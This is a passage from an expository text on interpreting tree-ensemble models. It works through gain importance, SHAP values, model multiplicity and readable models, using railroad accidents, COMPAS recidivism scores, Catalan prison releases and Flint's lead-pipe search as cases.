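|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme gradient boosting | 0.46 | $85,989 | 6.2 hours |
| Stochastic gradient boosting | 0.46 | $87,131 | 7.6 hours |
| Random forest | 0.45 | $88,939 | 10.3 hours |
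| Stepwise linear regression | 0.40 | $95,392 | 1.5 hours |
| Support vector machine | 0.05 | $102,771 | 2.3 hours |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.03 | $122,391 | 2.4 hours |

Dhingra and colleagues call all six methods suitable, although two of them explain almost none of the variation. They chose extreme gradient boosting, a boosted-tree method. Its average error is only about 10% smaller than linear regression's, and it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

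### How boosted trees grow

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe the software behind extreme gradient boosting. When the model predicts a number, the algorithm works like this:

1. Give every case the same starting prediction, such as the average loss.
2. Subtract the prediction from each actual loss to get the errors.
3. Grow a small tree that predicts the errors.
4. Add a fraction of that tree's output, called the learning rate, to the predictions.
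5. Return to step 2, often hundreds of times.

To choose a split in step 3, the algorithm computes the gain of every candidate:

gain = ½ × [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)² / (H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ

With squared error, G is the sum of the errors in a node and H is its number of cases. L and R are the left and right nodes. The constant λ shrinks the outputs of small nodes, and γ is a fixed penalty for each extra split. The gain is large when a split separates cases the model underestimated from cases it overestimated.

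Here are four fictional accidents, with losses and errors in thousands of dollars. The starting prediction is the average, 250.

| Accident | Ten or more cars derailed | Signals on the line | Loss | Error at the start | Error after one tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | 100 | −150 | −75 |
| 2 | no | yes | 100 | −150 | −75 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 300 | 50 | −25 |
| 4 | yes | no | 500 | 250 | 175 |

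Suppose λ and γ are 0, each tree makes one split, and the learning rate is 0.5. Splitting on derailed cars puts errors totaling −300 on one side and 300 on the other, so the gain is ½ × (300²/2 + 300²/2) = 45,000. Splitting on signals would gain 41,667, so the first tree splits on derailed cars. It predicts errors of −150 and 150, and the algorithm adds half of those to the predictions. For the remaining errors, splitting on signals gains 20,417 and splitting on derailed cars gains 11,250, so the second tree splits on signals.

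If the model stops there, the total gain is 65,417. Derailed cars account for 69% of it and signals for 31%. The software reports these shares as each variable's importance. XGBoost's documentation page *Feature importance* defines this as a fractional contribution based on the total gain of the variable's splits. It is the boosted-tree equivalent of impurity importance in a forest.

### What a 57% share of gain means

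| Variable | Share of total gain | Share of all splits |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded cars derailed | 57.5% | 29.0% |
| Signals | 20.2% | 17.0% |
| Empty cars derailed | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Track of class 4 | 6.5% | 17.3% |
| Weight of the train | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Ten others together | 3.6% | 15.5% |

In their abstract, Dhingra and colleagues write that derailed cars and missing signals "dominated as contributing factors in more than 57% and 20% of the accidents". These percentages are shares of gain, not of accidents. In the fictional example, derailed cars have 69% of the gain, but only half of the accidents derailed ten or more cars. Signals have 31% of the gain, and a quarter of the accidents happened without them. To learn how many real accidents happened on lines without signals, a railroad would count those accidents.

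The paper's conclusion instead calls the figures "accuracy gains" of 57%, 20% and 10%. That is wrong too, because shares of gain always add up to 100%, however badly the model predicts. Like impurity importance, they also include gains from fitting chance patterns in the training cases.

The top variable is no use for prevention, because a railroad can derail fewer cars only by changing something else, such as speed or the condition of the rails. The loss consists largely of damage to trains and track, so an accident that wrecks more cars costs more. The numbers of loaded cars, empty cars and locomotives derailed together account for 68% of the gain.

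Including these variables also hides the effects of things a railroad can change. If slower trains derail fewer cars, a model that already includes the number of derailed cars will assign little importance to speed. Dhingra and colleagues also replaced each train's recorded speed with a yes-or-no column for whether it exceeded the track's limit. A train at 25 mph and one at 60 therefore get the same value if both kept to their limits.

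### The partial-dependence plots and the case for signals

In the partial-dependence plots, predicted losses rise with the number of loaded cars derailed, up to about 40 cars. Predicted losses are higher for head-on and rear-end collisions than for other accidents, and highest when human error is the primary cause. They rise with the class of track and peak at class 7. That peak is not very reliable, because class 7 track is built for fast passenger trains and few freight accidents can have happened there.

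Losses peak in summer. Dhingra and colleagues attribute this to the grain harvest, when more traffic raises the risk of accidents. But their model predicts the cost of an accident, not the number of accidents. December is the only month in their ranking, and it accounts for 0.014% of the gain.

The same confusion weakens the study's advice on signals. Predicted losses are higher on lines without signals, but signals are largely meant to keep trains apart, so their main benefit should be fewer accidents. Suppose a line has ten accidents a year that cost $200,000 on average, and new signals prevent six that would have cost $100,000 each. The yearly loss falls from $2 million to $1.4 million, but the average loss per accident rises from $200,000 to $350,000, so the signals would look harmful in a study like this one.

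The plot for signals also holds the number of derailed cars fixed, so it leaves out any savings from less severe derailments. And lines without signals may differ in ways the records don't show. Investing in signals may well be good advice, but showing that would require comparing accidents per mile travelled before and after installation.

### SHAP values

A railroad that wants to know why the model predicted a high loss for one particular derailment can use SHAP values. Each variable's share of the gap between that prediction and the average is:

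φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of variables that doesn't include variable i. M is the total number of variables, |S| is the number in S, and f(S) is the average prediction when only the variables in S are known. The bracket on the right is how much the prediction changes when variable i also becomes known. That change depends on which variables were already known, so the formula averages it over every order in which the variables could be revealed.

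*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates this with two small models of a patient's risk of disease. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common.

| | Neither | Fever only | Cough only | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 25 |

For a patient with both symptoms, model A predicts 80, which is 60 above average. If we learn about the fever first, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40, and the cough then adds another 40. If we learn about the cough first, it adds 20 and the fever then adds 40. Averaging the two orders gives each symptom a SHAP value of 30. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points as they saw fit, an equal split was the most common answer.

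A cough raises the risk by 10 more in model B than in model A. It adds 25 if revealed first and 45 if revealed second, so its SHAP value is the average, 35. The fever's SHAP value stays at 30.

Model B relies on cough more than model A does, but with equal numbers of patients in each group, cough's share of the gain falls from 67% in model A to 44% in model B. This happens because a variable's gain depends on its position in the tree, and model A's tree splits on fever first while model B's splits on cough first. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that gain is not a reliable basis for comparing variables, which is another reason to be careful with the railroad ranking.

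The formula seems impractical to compute directly for real models, since the railroad data's 22 predictors alone give more than four million sets S. Lundberg and colleagues found a faster method for trees. Their algorithm follows the case down each tree. At a split on a known variable, it takes the case's own branch. At a split on an unknown variable, it takes both branches, weighted by how many training cases went each way. It handles all the sets at once by tracking what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each final node. Computing time then grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every variable. The algorithm explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 variables in 0.08 seconds.

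### SHAP values for crashes in North Carolina

In *ROADFIRST*, Reyya and Cheng (2024) tried to extend FHWA's systemic approach to causes that aren't features of the road. They trained random forests on 202,822 crashes in North Carolina, with 88 variables, to predict whether a crash involved alcohol, distraction or speeding. They then plotted the SHAP values for individual crashes.

Crashes between about 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. were much more likely to be classified as alcohol-related, and crashes on wet or busy roads were less likely. SHAP values for distraction were highest at speed limits of 40 to 50 mph. Wet or icy roads and dense traffic made the model more likely to predict speeding.

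Reyya and Cheng recommend that police look for drunk drivers on quiet roads for several hours after 11 p.m. But every case in their data is a crash, so the forest estimates the share of crashes that involve alcohol rather than the number of alcohol-related crashes. If four of ten night-time crashes on a quiet road involve alcohol, and 20 of 100 on a busy road do, the shares are 40% and 20%. Police who followed the SHAP values would patrol the quiet road, even though the busy road has five times as many drunk-driving crashes.

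The result for wet roads has a similar explanation. Rain probably causes extra crashes among sober drivers, which lowers the share of crashes that involve alcohol even if just as many people drive drunk. In support, Reyya and Cheng cite a national figure that 91% of alcohol-related crashes happen in clear or cloudy weather. That figure means little without the corresponding one for sober drivers, since most driving happens in such weather.

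Their maps of risky roads come from different forests, trained only on road features, so the SHAP plots don't show why a particular road is on a map. The mapping models also leave out time of day, the strongest variable for alcohol.

The maps mark roads where the forest's confidence exceeds 50%, but Reyya and Cheng rebalanced the training data so that rare causes appeared more often. If alcohol is involved in 5% of real crashes and 50% of the rebalanced ones, a confidence of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 5%. They don't report how accurate the forests were on the fifth of the data they set aside, but they propose before-and-after studies of any measures agencies choose this way.

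They also write that SHAP requires retraining the model on every subset of the variables. With 88 variables, that would mean training about 3 × 10²⁶ forests. The SHAP algorithm for trees needs only the forest already trained.

### Objections to SHAP values

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that SHAP values are a poor guide to action. Suppose a model scores people by 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 and has a variance of 1. The average score is 0 and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the SHAP value of x for that person is 2. That person might conclude that raising x further would help, but any change to x would lower their score.

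*True to the Model or True to the Data?* compares interventional SHAP values, which credit only variables the model uses, with observational ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on loan records and reset each applicant's variables to their averages, one at a time, in the order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the interventional order. In another experiment, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, ranking genes by observational values found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values.

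The loan result is convincing for that model, which was linear on the scale the researchers used and so had no peak like the one in Kumar and colleagues' example. But the result concerns only the model's prediction, and an applicant who closes a bank account to improve that prediction may be no more likely to repay.

Another objection is that duplicate columns can change SHAP values. If the records for model A contain the cough twice, a calculation that treats the copies as separate variables raises the fever's observational SHAP value from 30 to 33.3 and gives each cough column 13.3, although the patient and the prediction are the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two audits of the same model could therefore reach different results. Analysts can merge the copies first, or give all the credit to whichever variable causes the other, but both solutions require knowledge that the model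 doesn't contain.

Two papers argue that SHAP values can credit variables that don't matter to a prediction, where a variable matters if it belongs to some smallest set of facts that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples of this, and of variables that matter but score zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a variable that doesn't matter can outrank one that does, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

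For example, suppose a model flags any road that is icy or unlit, and half of the roads have each problem, independently. On an icy road with lights, the ice alone guarantees the flag, but the lights get a SHAP value of −0.125. The value is negative because lights make a flag less likely when it isn't known whether the road is icy. But a road crew that wants to know why this road was flagged needs to hear only about the ice.

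Better mathematics won't prevent misuse. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP plots but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for service.

### First-mover bias

SHAP values describe one trained model, and retraining can change them even when the predictions stay about as accurate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that boosting makes this worse. When several variables are correlated, an early tree splits on one of them, often because it fits only slightly better than the others. Later trees fit the remaining errors, and the researchers believe those errors tend to favour the variable already used. Over thousands of trees, that variable gets credit that should be shared equally among them.

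The mathematical illustration by Caraker and colleagues is weak. In it, the outcome depends only on a variable A, and a second variable, B, has a correlation of ρ with A. After one step on A, A's gain is 1/ρ² times B's, or 1.23 times at a correlation of 0.9. But the ratio was the same before that step, so choosing A first did not create its advantage. They concede that if A and B mattered equally, simple linear boosting would alternate between them. They think the way trees split and the random choice of columns for each tree break this alternation.

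The case therefore rests on their experiments. They generated 5,000 cases with 50 variables, split into ten groups of five that were correlated and should have received equal credit. As they added trees to a single model, the top variable's share of its group's importance grew steadily, but it stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values.

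They also repeated each method 50 times and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average of 30 models with different random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
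| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

DASH, the researchers' own remedy, trains 200 models with varied settings, giving each tree only 10% to 50% of the variables, and discards the models that predict poorly. It then selects up to 30 of the remaining models that rely on different variables, averages their SHAP values, and flags variables whose SHAP values differ widely between models. In this experiment, changing only the random seed worked just as well.

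The very large model was the least consistent across its own results even when the variables were uncorrelated, and it also predicted worst. First-mover bias can't explain the gap in consistency at zero correlation, so the better evidence for that bias is that the gap grows at higher correlations.

The differences can be much larger in real data. On breast cancer records with 30 variables, including 21 pairs with correlations above 0.9, agreement was 0.376 for the best single model, 0.862 for averaging over seeds and 0.925 for DASH. A random forest, whose trees don't depend on one another, reached 0.922. On California housing data, with milder correlations, DASH improved agreement only from 0.969 to 0.978, which could be chance.

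A stable ranking can still be wrong, because averaging spreads credit among correlated variables even when only one of them affects the outcome. When only one of two variables affected the outcome and their correlation was 0.9, the best single model assigned 6.8% of the credit to the irrelevant variable, averaging over seeds assigned it 7.4%, and DASH assigned it 8.9%. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH assigned it 17.3%.

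Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that no ranking can always match the model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of variables. If two equally good models rank signals and track class in opposite orders, any fixed order contradicts one of them. The researchers recommend reporting a tie in such cases. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed.

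Their theory also predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, boosted trees will split on the first-chosen variable 5.3 times as often as on the others in its group. Caraker and colleagues measured ratios of only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the bias is real but much smaller than predicted.

Dhingra and colleagues published a ranking from a single boosted model. They dropped variables with correlations above 0.75, which should limit the effect of correlation on the ranking, but busy main lines probably still tend to have both signals and better track. A different seed could shift some of the gain from signals to track class, or the reverse. Retraining the model with 30 seeds would take about eight days at 6.2 hours each, or less if the settings stayed fixed. If the two variables kept swapping ranks, the researchers could give them one combined score.

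## Recidivism in Broward County, where equally accurate models disagree

By retraining with many seeds, a railroad could measure how much chance changes the variable ranking from one kind of model, but it would not learn whether a different, equally accurate model relies on other variables. Breiman called this problem the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

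In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) developed a way to measure the problem and applied it to criminal records from Broward County, Florida. They wanted to know how much COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, relies on race and sex. The company that sells COMPAS keeps the formula secret, but the news organisation ProPublica had published the scores of thousands of Broward defendants.

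### Two rules with the same error

Fisher and colleagues express permutation importance as a ratio:

model reliance = error after shuffling a variable ÷ error before shuffling it

A value of 1 means shuffling leaves the error unchanged, and 2 means shuffling doubles it. *Model class reliance* is the lowest and highest model reliance among all good models of a chosen kind. A model is good if its error is within a set margin of a reference model's.

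Suppose a fictional county follows 100 people for two years after their release.

| Group | People | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25, three or more prior offences | 40 | 32 |
| Under 25, fewer prior offences | 10 | 5 |
| 25 or over, three or more prior offences | 10 | 5 |
| 25 or over, fewer prior offences | 40 | 8 |

One rule predicts that people under 25 will reoffend and that older people will not. Out of 100 people, it is wrong about 13 younger people who did not reoffend and 13 older people who did, an error of 26%. Shuffling the ages gives everyone an even chance of counting as under 25, which raises the error to 50%. The rule's reliance on age is the ratio of these errors, 50 ÷ 26, or 1.92. Its reliance on prior offences is 1, because it doesn't use them and shuffling them leaves the error unchanged. A second rule, based on prior offences, has the same error, but its reliance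 is 1.92 on prior offences and 1 on age.

| Who the rule predicts will reoffend | Error | Reliance on age | Reliance on prior offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People under 25 | 26% | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| People with three or more prior offences | 26% | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| People who meet both conditions | 26% | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| People who meet either condition | 26% | 1.46 | 1.46 |

No rule based on these two variables can have an error rate below 26%, so the county can't choose among the four on accuracy. Model class reliance ranges from 1.00 to 1.92 for both variables. An analyst who happened to choose the age rule would report that prior offences don't matter, although 74% of people with three or more reoffended, compared with 26% of the others. Collecting more records would not break the tie if the proportions stayed the same.

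None of the four good rules ignores both variables, although the two ranges could suggest that one might. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) therefore plots each good model's reliance on one variable against its reliance on another. For the fictional county, the points slope downwards because a rule that relies less on age has to rely more on prior offences. Correlated variables often produce this pattern.

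### What COMPAS relies on

Fisher and colleagues could not examine COMPAS directly, so they trained other models to predict its scores for violent reoffending rather than whether defendants actually reoffended. Their data covered 3,373 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian.

They used a flexible kind of model that predicts a person's score from how closely the person resembles each of 500 training defendants. They counted a model as good if its squared error was no more than about 10% above the reference model's. Using data from the other 2,873 defendants, they measured how much the models relied on different variables by shuffling race and sex together, and then age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony.

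| Measure | Race and sex | Age, prior offences and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Error after dropping the variables and refitting, as a ratio | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% confidence interval for that range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The ranges of model class reliance do not overlap, so every good model of this kind relies more on age and criminal record than on race and sex. This result is firmer than a ranking from one model, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

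Applying the result to COMPAS requires assuming that at least one of the good models relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does. Nobody can check this without COMPAS's formula. In simulations, Fisher and colleagues used straight-line models to study curved relationships. Their intervals remained reliable when the curvature was moderate but failed when it was stronger.

Even if the assumption holds, COMPAS might not rely on race and sex at all, or it might rely on them so much that shuffling them would raise its error by 56%. Fisher and colleagues describe this range as running from no role to a modest one, though a defendant might not consider a 56% increase in error modest.

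The analysis also can't rule out racial bias in COMPAS. As Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, prior offences can act as a proxy for race because arrest rates differ between groups, and this analysis would count reliance on that proxy as reliance on criminal history.

### Counting the good models

Reoffending is hard to predict, and noise in the outcome tends to produce many good models, as *VAR* (2025) explains. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents software that finds every small tree nearly as good as the best one. Ten yes-or-no variables and four levels allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. The software discards whole families of them once it can prove that no member is good enough.

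On the COMPAS data, about a trillion trees came within 15% of the best, measured by their error plus a small penalty for each final node. That margin is generous, since if the best tree were wrong 30% of the time, trees wrong 34.5% of the time would qualify, ignoring the penalty. Many of the trees also have the same logic in a different arrangement. A tree that splits on age and then on prior offences can make the same predictions as one that splits in the opposite order, and *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) found a substantial number of such duplicates in sets like this one.

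Even so, the best tree can give different rankings from the other good trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared rankings from the single best tree with rankings from at least 10,000 good ones, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Agreement was 0.71 on diabetes records but −0.22 on bank records. Using the best 100 trees raised agreement on the bank records to 0.64, so an agency may not need to find every good tree. Xin and colleagues found that random forests sample the set of good trees poorly, so the trees inside a forest are not a good substitute.

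### How far one forest's ranking moves

A ranking can also change when an analyst changes only the random seed. In *optRF*, Lange, Gültas and colleagues (2025) grew forests ten times on each of 45 genetic data sets and measured how well the runs agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Average agreement between runs | 500 trees | Number of trees that optRF recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.955 | 0.996 |
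| Importance scores | 0.376 | 0.956 |

Stable predictions therefore don't guarantee a stable ranking. Lange and colleagues used maize records with 264 cases and 1,134 genetic markers, and selected the top 5% of markers in each run. With 500 trees, only 14% of the selected markers were chosen in all ten runs. This rose to 74% with 17,000 trees.

All 45 data sets had more variables than cases. Most agencies have more cases than variables and may need far fewer trees. optRF recommended 75,000 trees for a set of wheat records with 61 cases and 9,000 for another with 759 cases and the same number of variables.

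Importance scores vary with the sample of records, and growing more trees does not remove that variation. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) trained forests on 100 random selections of student records, each containing 80% of the cases. In one small data set, the second and third variables had average importances of 0.073 and 0.064, with standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.016, so their order is unreliable. The scores were much more stable in another data set, where the top two variables averaged 0.512 and 0.137, with standard deviations below 0.01. The standard deviations in both data sets understate how much a fresh sample could change the scores, because any two selections share about 80% of their cases.

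An agency can estimate this variation by resampling its records many times and growing a new forest with a new seed each time. If the same person or road appears in several rows, the agency should resample whole people or roads, not single rows. It can then report the number of trees and resamples and a range of ranks for each variable, such as "second to fifth". *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) provides confidence intervals for ranks, and *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) provides tests of whether the top few variables and their order are stable.

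Reporting a group of top-ranked variables is usually safer than naming the single most important one. *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (2026) re-ranked variables 20 times, changing only the seeds or the sample. Its new importance measure made the top group more consistent, but not the variable ranked first.

A range of ranks from one method still omits good models that the method never produces. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) treats this omission as a separate problem from instability and recommends a measure that addresses both. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) introduced that measure, which finds all the good models for each of many resamples of the data and combines their importance scores. At the time, it worked only for decision trees and a few kinds of linear model, because analysts had no way to find every good model of other kinds.

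In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) widen the range given for each variable's importance to allow for other variables missing from the records. To test this, they split the records of 6,907 people in the COMPAS data into two halves, replaced the real outcomes in each half with a different tree's predictions, and hid which half each person was in. They therefore knew each variable's true importance, and their ranges contained it at least 80% of the time, as intended. However, they set the amount of missing information to its true value, which an agency would have to guess.

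The guess can change the result. In a set of loan records, the best model was right 71% of the time, and a credit agency's risk score was important to every nearly optimal model. When Donnelly and colleagues allowed for enough missing information to include models that were right 68% of the time, some models did not rely on the score at all.

### Rudin's case for readable models

When there are many good models, any one ranking is less reliable, but it is also more likely that at least one model is short enough to read. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that agencies should look for such a model instead of explaining a complicated one.

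Rudin's main objection is that an explanation of a complicated model has to be wrong somewhere, because if a simpler model matched it perfectly, the agency could use that instead. An explanation that agrees with 90% of the predictions is wrong about the other 10%, and the people affected can't tell which group they are in. Rudin criticises ProPublica on similar grounds. It fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race, but COMPAS could produce the same pattern from age and criminal history.

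Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it.

As an alternative, Rudin presents a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in the Broward data. It predicts an arrest within two years for

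- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that the rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed cases in Broward County.

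That comparison does not show that short rules can match a tree ensemble, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), which Rudin co-wrote, provides better evidence. It compares models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who reoffends than to a random person who doesn't. For two-year predictions in Broward County, the best readable models and the best other models differed in AUC by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. In Kentucky, the best readable models did about as well as boosted trees.

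In Broward County, however, the best readable models added up separate contributions from each variable, which makes them harder to follow than a three-rule list. In Kentucky, a method that produces short scoring tables did worse than the other readable models.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to justify because it would produce the evidence needed to apply the ban.

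### Prison releases in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested readable models on prison releases in Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. The researchers trained a scoring system, which adds up whole-number points, and a boosted-tree model to predict who would return to prison for a new offence within five years. They tested both on 1,881 people released in 2019.

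| Model | Balanced accuracy | Reoffenders missed | False alarms among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 84.3% | 5.2% |
| Boosted trees | 70.7% | 12.1% | 46.6% |
| Scoring system | 70.0% | 17.0% | 43.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 scoring systems | 70.6% | 31.1% | 27.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. The scoring system nearly matches the boosted trees on this measure, though it misses more reoffenders and raises fewer false alarms. RisCanvi, a logistic regression, is also a fairly simple model, so simplicity alone does not make a model accurate.

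Singh and Castillo also collected 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. The points for each variable differed widely, but two systems chosen at random agreed on 91% of predictions. Agreement could be as low as 55% among 78 models that are each wrong a third of the time, according to their formula. Most of the disagreements concerned people near the cutoff between the two predictions.

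The models can therefore differ on which variables matter and still make similar predictions about people. An agency that only wants forecasts might accept any of the 78 models, but one that wants to learn which variables matter would reach different conclusions depending on the model it used.

When the models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo recommend using the lowest score, much as a court gives a defendant the benefit of the doubt. Compared with the single scoring system, this cuts the false alarm rate from 43% to 28% but raises the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy hardly changes, so the choice depends on how an agency weighs unnecessary detention against new crimes.

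### When the match fails

Readable models don't always predict as well as more complex ones. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), boosted trees outperformed a readable score at predicting hospital falls. The review *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025) reports that black-box methods often perform better than traditional ones, but that their use in clinics has been limited so far. Philadelphia's homicide forecast covered a much rarer outcome than reoffending in general, so results from Broward County may not apply there.

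In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable model. The paper treats this as a real loss of accuracy and favours combining an accurate black box with explanations. But the largest two-year gap in Broward County was also 1.7 points, and *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* describes the models' performance there as very similar. The papers therefore disagree partly about how much accuracy is worth. An agency could see what the gap means in practice by comparing how many reoffenders each model would identify if it selected only as many people as the agency can supervise.

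Rudin replies that readable models help analysts find mistakes in the data, an advantage that comparisons on a fixed data set don't measure. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, but interpreting the results and correcting the data led to significant improvements. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack analysts who can build them.

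### Readable rules and causes

A readable model shows which inputs it uses, but it is no better than a forest at showing what would change the outcome. In the fictional county, one agency could adopt the age rule and another the rule about prior offences. Staff at both agencies could read their rule and confirm that it is right 74% of the time, yet form different ideas about why people reoffend. In Broward County, sealing someone's old convictions could change the rule list's prediction without changing that person's behaviour.

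Like other permutation scores, model reliance reflects causal effects only under strict conditions, such as having data on every confounder. Fisher and colleagues derive a formula showing that, even then, the ratio depends on how noisy the outcome is. If a programme prevented the same number of offences in two settings, it would get a lower score in the one where reoffending is harder to predict.

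Readable models can also contain causal assumptions that did not come from the data. Singh and Castillo required that progress in rehabilitation, such as more education, could never raise a prisoner's score. This is sensible for a score that affects parole, because it avoids penalising people for making progress. But since the researchers imposed this rule, a lower score for prisoners with more education is not evidence that education prevents crime.

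## Flint's search for lead pipes, where digging tested the predictions

A prediction about reoffending takes years to check. In Flint, Michigan, crews could check a prediction about a buried pipe by digging it up.

In April 2014 Flint began drawing its water from the Flint River without treating it properly. The water corroded the city's service lines, which connect homes to the water mains, and lead leached into the tap water. In 2016 the city began replacing lines made of lead or galvanised steel, but nobody knew which homes had them. In *ActiveRemediation* (2018), Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues describe the boosted-tree model they built to find these lines.

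### Unreliable records

Federal rules required Flint to keep an inventory of its lead lines, but the city had not kept one. Officials eventually found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of hand-marked maps in the water department's basement. The researchers combined these with water tests and the city's data on 55,893 properties, including their age and value. The model also used confirmed pipe materials in neighbouring homes, according to Michigan Public (2019).

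A service line has a public part under the street and a private part that runs into the house. The table compares the city's records with what inspectors and crews found.

| City record | Homes checked | Copper on both parts | Other materials on at least one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,489 | 1,115 | 25% |
| Copper and lead | 1,076 | 109 | 90% |
| Galvanised or other | 2,094 | 113 | 95% |
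| Lead | 84 | 24 | 71% |
| Unknown | 2,034 | 152 | 93% |

The other materials were nearly always lead or galvanised steel, so a home with no usable record was more likely to have a hazardous line than one with "lead" on its card.

These percentages are higher than in the city as a whole because crews mostly dug where they expected lead. In the first large round of work, crews found lead in the public part of the pipe at 165 of 171 excavations. Officials had chosen those homes for reasons such as high lead levels in the water, and most were in three neighbourhoods. A model trained only on those homes would predict too much lead elsewhere.

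The researchers therefore asked for a cheaper way to sample the rest of the city. A hydrovac truck loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it up, exposing both parts of the line through a small hole. An inspection could cost as little as $250, compared with at least $2,500 for a full excavation, although 20% to 25% of attempts failed. Officials let the researchers choose many of the homes to inspect, and some of those homes formed a representative sample.

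### Choosing where to dig

The model has two layers. The first, a boosted-tree model built with XGBoost, estimates the probability that each part of a line is hazardous. The second adjusts these probabilities for location, since nearby homes may share features missing from the records, such as the same builder.

Some voting precincts had many excavations and others had none, so the second layer pulls estimates for precincts with little data towards the citywide pattern. If two excavations in a precinct both found lead, its estimate would rise much less than if 200 all did. Montgomery County's estimates similarly pulled an intersection's crash count towards its predicted number.

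Abernethy and colleagues recommended replacing pipes at the homes with the highest predicted probability of lead pipes. They proposed choosing homes for inspection at random but favouring uncertain ones, typically those with a probability near 70%, because confirming a near-certain case adds little information to the model.

Inspections also save money only where there is enough doubt. A replacement crew that finds copper has wasted about $2,500. If p is the probability that a line is hazardous, a $250 inspection pays for itself when

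(1 − p) × $2,500 > $250

or when p is below 90%. Above that, the crew should start digging without an inspection.

This rule needs *calibrated* probabilities. If the model gives 100 homes a probability of 95%, about 95 of them should have hazardous lines. If only 80 do, skipping the inspections saves $25,000, but the crews waste $50,000 digging up 20 copper lines.

### Accuracy on excavated homes

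Abernethy and colleagues tested the model on 1,606 excavated homes kept out of the training data. It classified 91.6% of them correctly. In repeated tests its AUC averaged 0.939, and a random forest did almost as well.

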